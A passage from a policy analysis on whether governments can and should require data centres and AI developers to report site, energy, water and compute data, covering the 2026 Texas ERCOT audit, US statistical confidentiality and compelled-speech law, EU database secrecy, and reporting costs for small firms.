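Developers also worry about security, particularly if a government publishes a site's exact location. The security argument for withholding a finished data centre's location is weak, because the building is visible in satellite images and campaigners have probably already mapped it. The argument is stronger for withholding the layout of backup power and the settings that protect a site from voltage changes, because an attacker could use these details and satellite images don't show them.

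The case for publication is strongest for local effects. Residents who want to know whether a data centre will strain their wells need figures for that site before the data centre gets its permits. Publication also lets more people check the data, as when the Uptime Institute found gaps in Microsoft's and Google's Dutch forms. Some companies not only withhold data from the public but also ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) describes a bipartisan House bill against such agreements and Representative Greg Landsman's plan to combine it with a requirement to disclose water use.

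### The Texas audit

Texas provides the best evidence of how companies respond to different rules on access. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that wanted to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. The state would refuse to connect any project that did not comply, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

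ERCOT promised to keep individual answers to its questionnaire confidential and to publish only combined results, if any. The questionnaire had more than 250 questions in nine sections, including water sources, cooling, financial assistance and ownership, and developers had to attest that their answers were accurate. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) counted 247 projects that had requested at least 75 MW and 214 that had requested between 25 and 75 MW. Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, called the survey "very, very intrusive" and said it went beyond what ERCOT needed to decide on connections.

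By early December, 95 percent of the projects had responded. ERCOT then asked developers for permission to publish each project's energy use, water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. As of 3 December, the developers of only six of 433 projects had agreed (Skinner 2026, *Texas makes it harder to track where new data centers are being built*). In response, ERCOT offered to publish each project's county instead of its coordinates and moved the deadline from 4 to 15 December.

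Two earlier Texas surveys help to interpret these numbers.

| Request | Cost of refusing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Water Development Board's annual survey, 2025 | Fine of up to $500 | 17% |
| Utility commission's water and energy survey, 2026 | None | Under a third |
| ERCOT's audit, 2026 | No grid connection | 95% |
| ERCOT's request to publish answers, by 3 December | None | 1.4% |

The audit's high response rate is weak evidence that confidentiality works, because ERCOT could also withhold grid connections. A developer with a stalled project had far more to lose than $500. State regulators had told legislators in August that they lacked explicit authority over the questions on community impact and would rely on voluntary attestations, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The threat to withhold a connection made up for that lack of authority, but it would be much weaker once a site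 was operating. Texas would need a larger fine, or another penalty, to get annual reports from existing sites.

The fact that only six volunteered is better evidence that companies will not publish site data unless they have to, though more might be willing to share some of it. The deadline had not passed, and ERCOT refused to let developers choose which items to release, so a company willing to publish its water use but not its noise levels had to decline altogether. KEDT reports that the state will not list the projects that decline, which removes one reason to agree.

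Secrecy put residents at a disadvantage. Abbott had also paused environmental permits for data centres during the audit, and the state's environmental agency began issuing them again by 16 November. The audit's findings were not due until 10 December, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. High Plains Public Radio's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that the agency had resumed permits without sharing the results with communities.

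When data centres don't report their water use, officials have to estimate it. Temple McKinnon of the Water Development Board told legislators that her staff project past use forward and consult other databases, which she called "forensic accounting" (KETR, *Texas asked data centers to report their water use*, 2026). The number of data centres the board surveys rose from 22 to 341 in two years, so there can be little past use to project for most of them.

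### The American law on statistical secrecy

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 would cover the EIA's proposed data centre survey, Form EIA-872, and the agency would publish only totals. Under the act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, an agency that collects answers for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality can use them only for statistics. It can't release them for another purpose in a form that identifies a company unless the company consents. An official who knowingly breaks this rule faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

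If the EIA has designated answers as purely statistical, the act also bars it from using the main energy statutes to release identifiable data for any non-statistical purpose. However, the agency can appoint outside researchers as its agents, who may see the data for statistical work but face the same penalties. The U.S. Code also allows it to pass answers to law enforcement to prosecute a company for false reporting, if another law sets a penalty for that.

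These protections conflict with one reason for collecting the data. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wanted the survey to help ensure that technology companies keep their promise to pay a fair share of utility costs. If the EIA made its usual confidentiality pledge, it could publish the average electricity use of data centres in a state, but it could not tell a regulator that a particular company had broken that promise.

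The EIA could avoid this problem by dividing the form into an open part and a confidential part. The act lets an agency collect data for purposes other than statistics if it keeps that data separate and tells the public beforehand. The open part could cover a site's name, county and annual electricity and water use, and the confidential part its server types and utilisation. The agency would have to decide on the division before sending the first form, because it can't withdraw a pledge that companies have already relied on.

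County totals can reveal how much electricity individual sites use, just as compute totals could reveal individual developers' figures when there are only a handful of developers. Suppose a county's three data centres use 500, 40 and 10 GWh a year, and the published total is 550 GWh. The owner of the second site could subtract its own 40 GWh and learn that the largest site used at most 510 GWh, which is within 2 percent of the true figure. Statistical agencies usually withhold such totals. They may also have to withhold a neighbouring county's total, so that nobody can work out the missing one by subtracting the others from the state total. Because data centres cluster in a few places and vary greatly in size, the withheld totals could be for the counties where residents most want the information.

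The new category in utilities' reports to the EIA raises a similar problem. The agency publishes those reports utility by utility. If a rural utility served only one data centre, its entry would show how much electricity that site bought and what it paid.

### Secrecy in the European scheme

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive makes data in the European database public only in combined form. The Commission's 2024 regulation went further and required officials to keep each site's data confidential. An operator that ignores its duty to publish can therefore keep its figures from the public even after reporting them.

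Dietrich reports that the Commission insisted in February 2025 that its database was confidential and secure. This did not reassure the large cloud companies that were refusing to report because the Netherlands had published its operators' forms. These companies also told landlords not to report on buildings where they were the only tenant. Dietrich recommends that the EU instruct national authorities to keep the data secret.

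That might increase the number of reports, but it would also end the outside checking that exposed errors in the Dutch forms. The EU's planned rating labels are a compromise. They would show each site's grades for energy and water efficiency but keep its total consumption secret, so a large site could get an A for water and still be its town's biggest water user.

### The survey that a court stopped

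American agencies must also normally give public notice under the Paperwork Reduction Act before they use a form to collect data. In an emergency, for example if waiting is likely to harm the public, an agency can ask the White House's budget office (OMB) to approve the form without most of that notice.

On 24 January 2024 the EIA asked OMB for emergency approval of a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use (Baker McKenzie, 2024). It argued that a rising Bitcoin price would increase mining while winter weather was straining the grid. OMB approved the request, and the EIA told 82 companies (Rowe, 2024) to respond. On 22 February the mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued. They complained of "contrived and self-inflicted urgency" and argued that the rapid approval broke the Paperwork Reduction Act. They also objected that some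 of the data was proprietary (Utility Dive).

The next day, hours before Riot's deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the survey for 14 days. The order stopped the EIA from forcing companies to answer, according to *NCLA Wins Order Blocking Dep’t of Energy’s Unlawful Demand* (2024), a statement from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which backed the lawsuit.

The two sides reached a settlement on 1 March. In the *Settlement Agreement* (2024), the EIA promised to destroy every answer it had received or would receive, and to start again with a new public notice. The agency therefore lost even the data from companies that had not objected.

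The court did not decide whether the EIA can make miners report their electricity use, so the case does not cast much doubt on its power to question data centres. The case does show that claiming an emergency is risky when the problem has been growing for years. The EIA is using the ordinary procedure for Form EIA-872, which delays the first data but removes the argument that worked against it in 2024.

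### When a report counts as compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are fairly lenient when a business has to disclose facts about what it sells. Under a test from a 1985 Supreme Court case, the disclosure must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and not unduly burdensome. If a court decides the test does not apply, the government has to justify the law much more thoroughly. Judges disagree about how far the lenient test extends beyond advertising and labels.

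A legal challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups to two California climate laws is testing how far a state can require companies to publish information. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend either law. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended SB 261 while it considered the case but let SB 253 continue. It heard arguments in January 2026. The state set a first deadline of 10 August 2026 for emissions reports.

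The Ninth Circuit did not explain why it treated the two laws differently. One plausible reason is that emissions are measured quantities, while a company's account of its climate risks involves opinion and prediction. The same court made a similar distinction in 2024, when it ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. By that reasoning, a law that made data centres publish their electricity and water use would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that made developers publish their views on AI's dangers.

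Since 1 January 2026, California's AI training data law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they trained on. xAI sued a few days before the law took effect, arguing that the summary would expose trade secrets and compel speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win.

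Courts usually apply a less strict test to confidential reports to an agency, because the company does not have to say anything to the public. In 1950 the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's power to demand reports from salt producers, holding that a demand is lawful if the agency has the authority to make it, it is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected an investment fund's claim that reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission was compelled speech, partly because the Commission was the only audience.

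Courts can strike down a reporting requirement even if the government keeps the data confidential. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state confidential lists of their major donors. The ruling protected freedom of association, which a report on electricity use would hardly affect. A question about which research groups or campaigners a developer funds would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

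### Trade secrets that the government already holds

Property rights also limit what an agency can do with data it already holds. In a 1984 case about test data that the chemical company Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court ruled that a trade secret can be property. If the government promises secrecy and then publishes the data, it may have to pay compensation. It is in a much stronger position if the law made clear, when the company submitted the data, that it might be published. A legislature that wants site figures to be public in five years should therefore say so before the first reports arrive.

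Journalists and competitors can also request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, companies can qualify for this exemption without proving that release would cause them substantial competitive harm. Data that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy is generally exempt. Without a rule requiring publication, most compute reports would probably stay secret.

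### The burden on small firms

Filling in a form costs a small company almost as much as a large one, so reporting takes a larger share of a small company's budget. The EIA estimates that its survey will cost about $827 per response. A site with 1 MW of IT capacity, a 70 percent load and a PUE of 1.2 uses about 7,400 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $590,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The survey would add 0.14 percent to that electricity bill, compared with 0.0014 percent for a site a hundred times as large. Even for the small site, the added cost is too low to drive anyone out of business.

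At the hourly rate the EIA uses, the Commerce Department's abandoned compute reports would have cost each company about $32,000 a year, compared with roughly $140 million for the computing in a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

The burden goes beyond the cost of the form. Large companies have lawyers to work out which figures count as trade secrets and can supply much of the data from their own systems, while a small colocation owner may have to chase dozens of tenants for it. Dietrich found signs in the Dutch forms that many businesses running their own data centres had misunderstood their duties, and both the Netherlands and Germany can penalise operators that fail to comply. The argument that reporting favours large companies is therefore strongest when the questions are complicated and the threshold is low. Governments can reduce the problem by asking small sites fewer questions or by getting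 their electricity figures from utilities.

Small open-source teams are a harder case because they often rent machines for a few hours and receive no electricity bill. Raza and colleagues propose a short voluntary record of hardware, training time and estimated energy and water use, in which teams could use regional averages where they lacked local data. They worry that the many modified versions of an open model could together use more computing than the original. They estimate that the modified versions of Llama 3 used between half and three times the original's 7.7 million GPU-hours.

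Their own inputs suggest much less. They cite 146 documented versions of the model, each of which took between 1 and 500 GPU-hours. Even at 500 each, they would total 73,000 GPU-hours, about 1 percent of the original model's. Reaching half would take at least 7,700 versions of that size. That many undocumented versions may exist, but on the evidence so far, a compute reporting law could exempt small teams and miss very little of the total compute.
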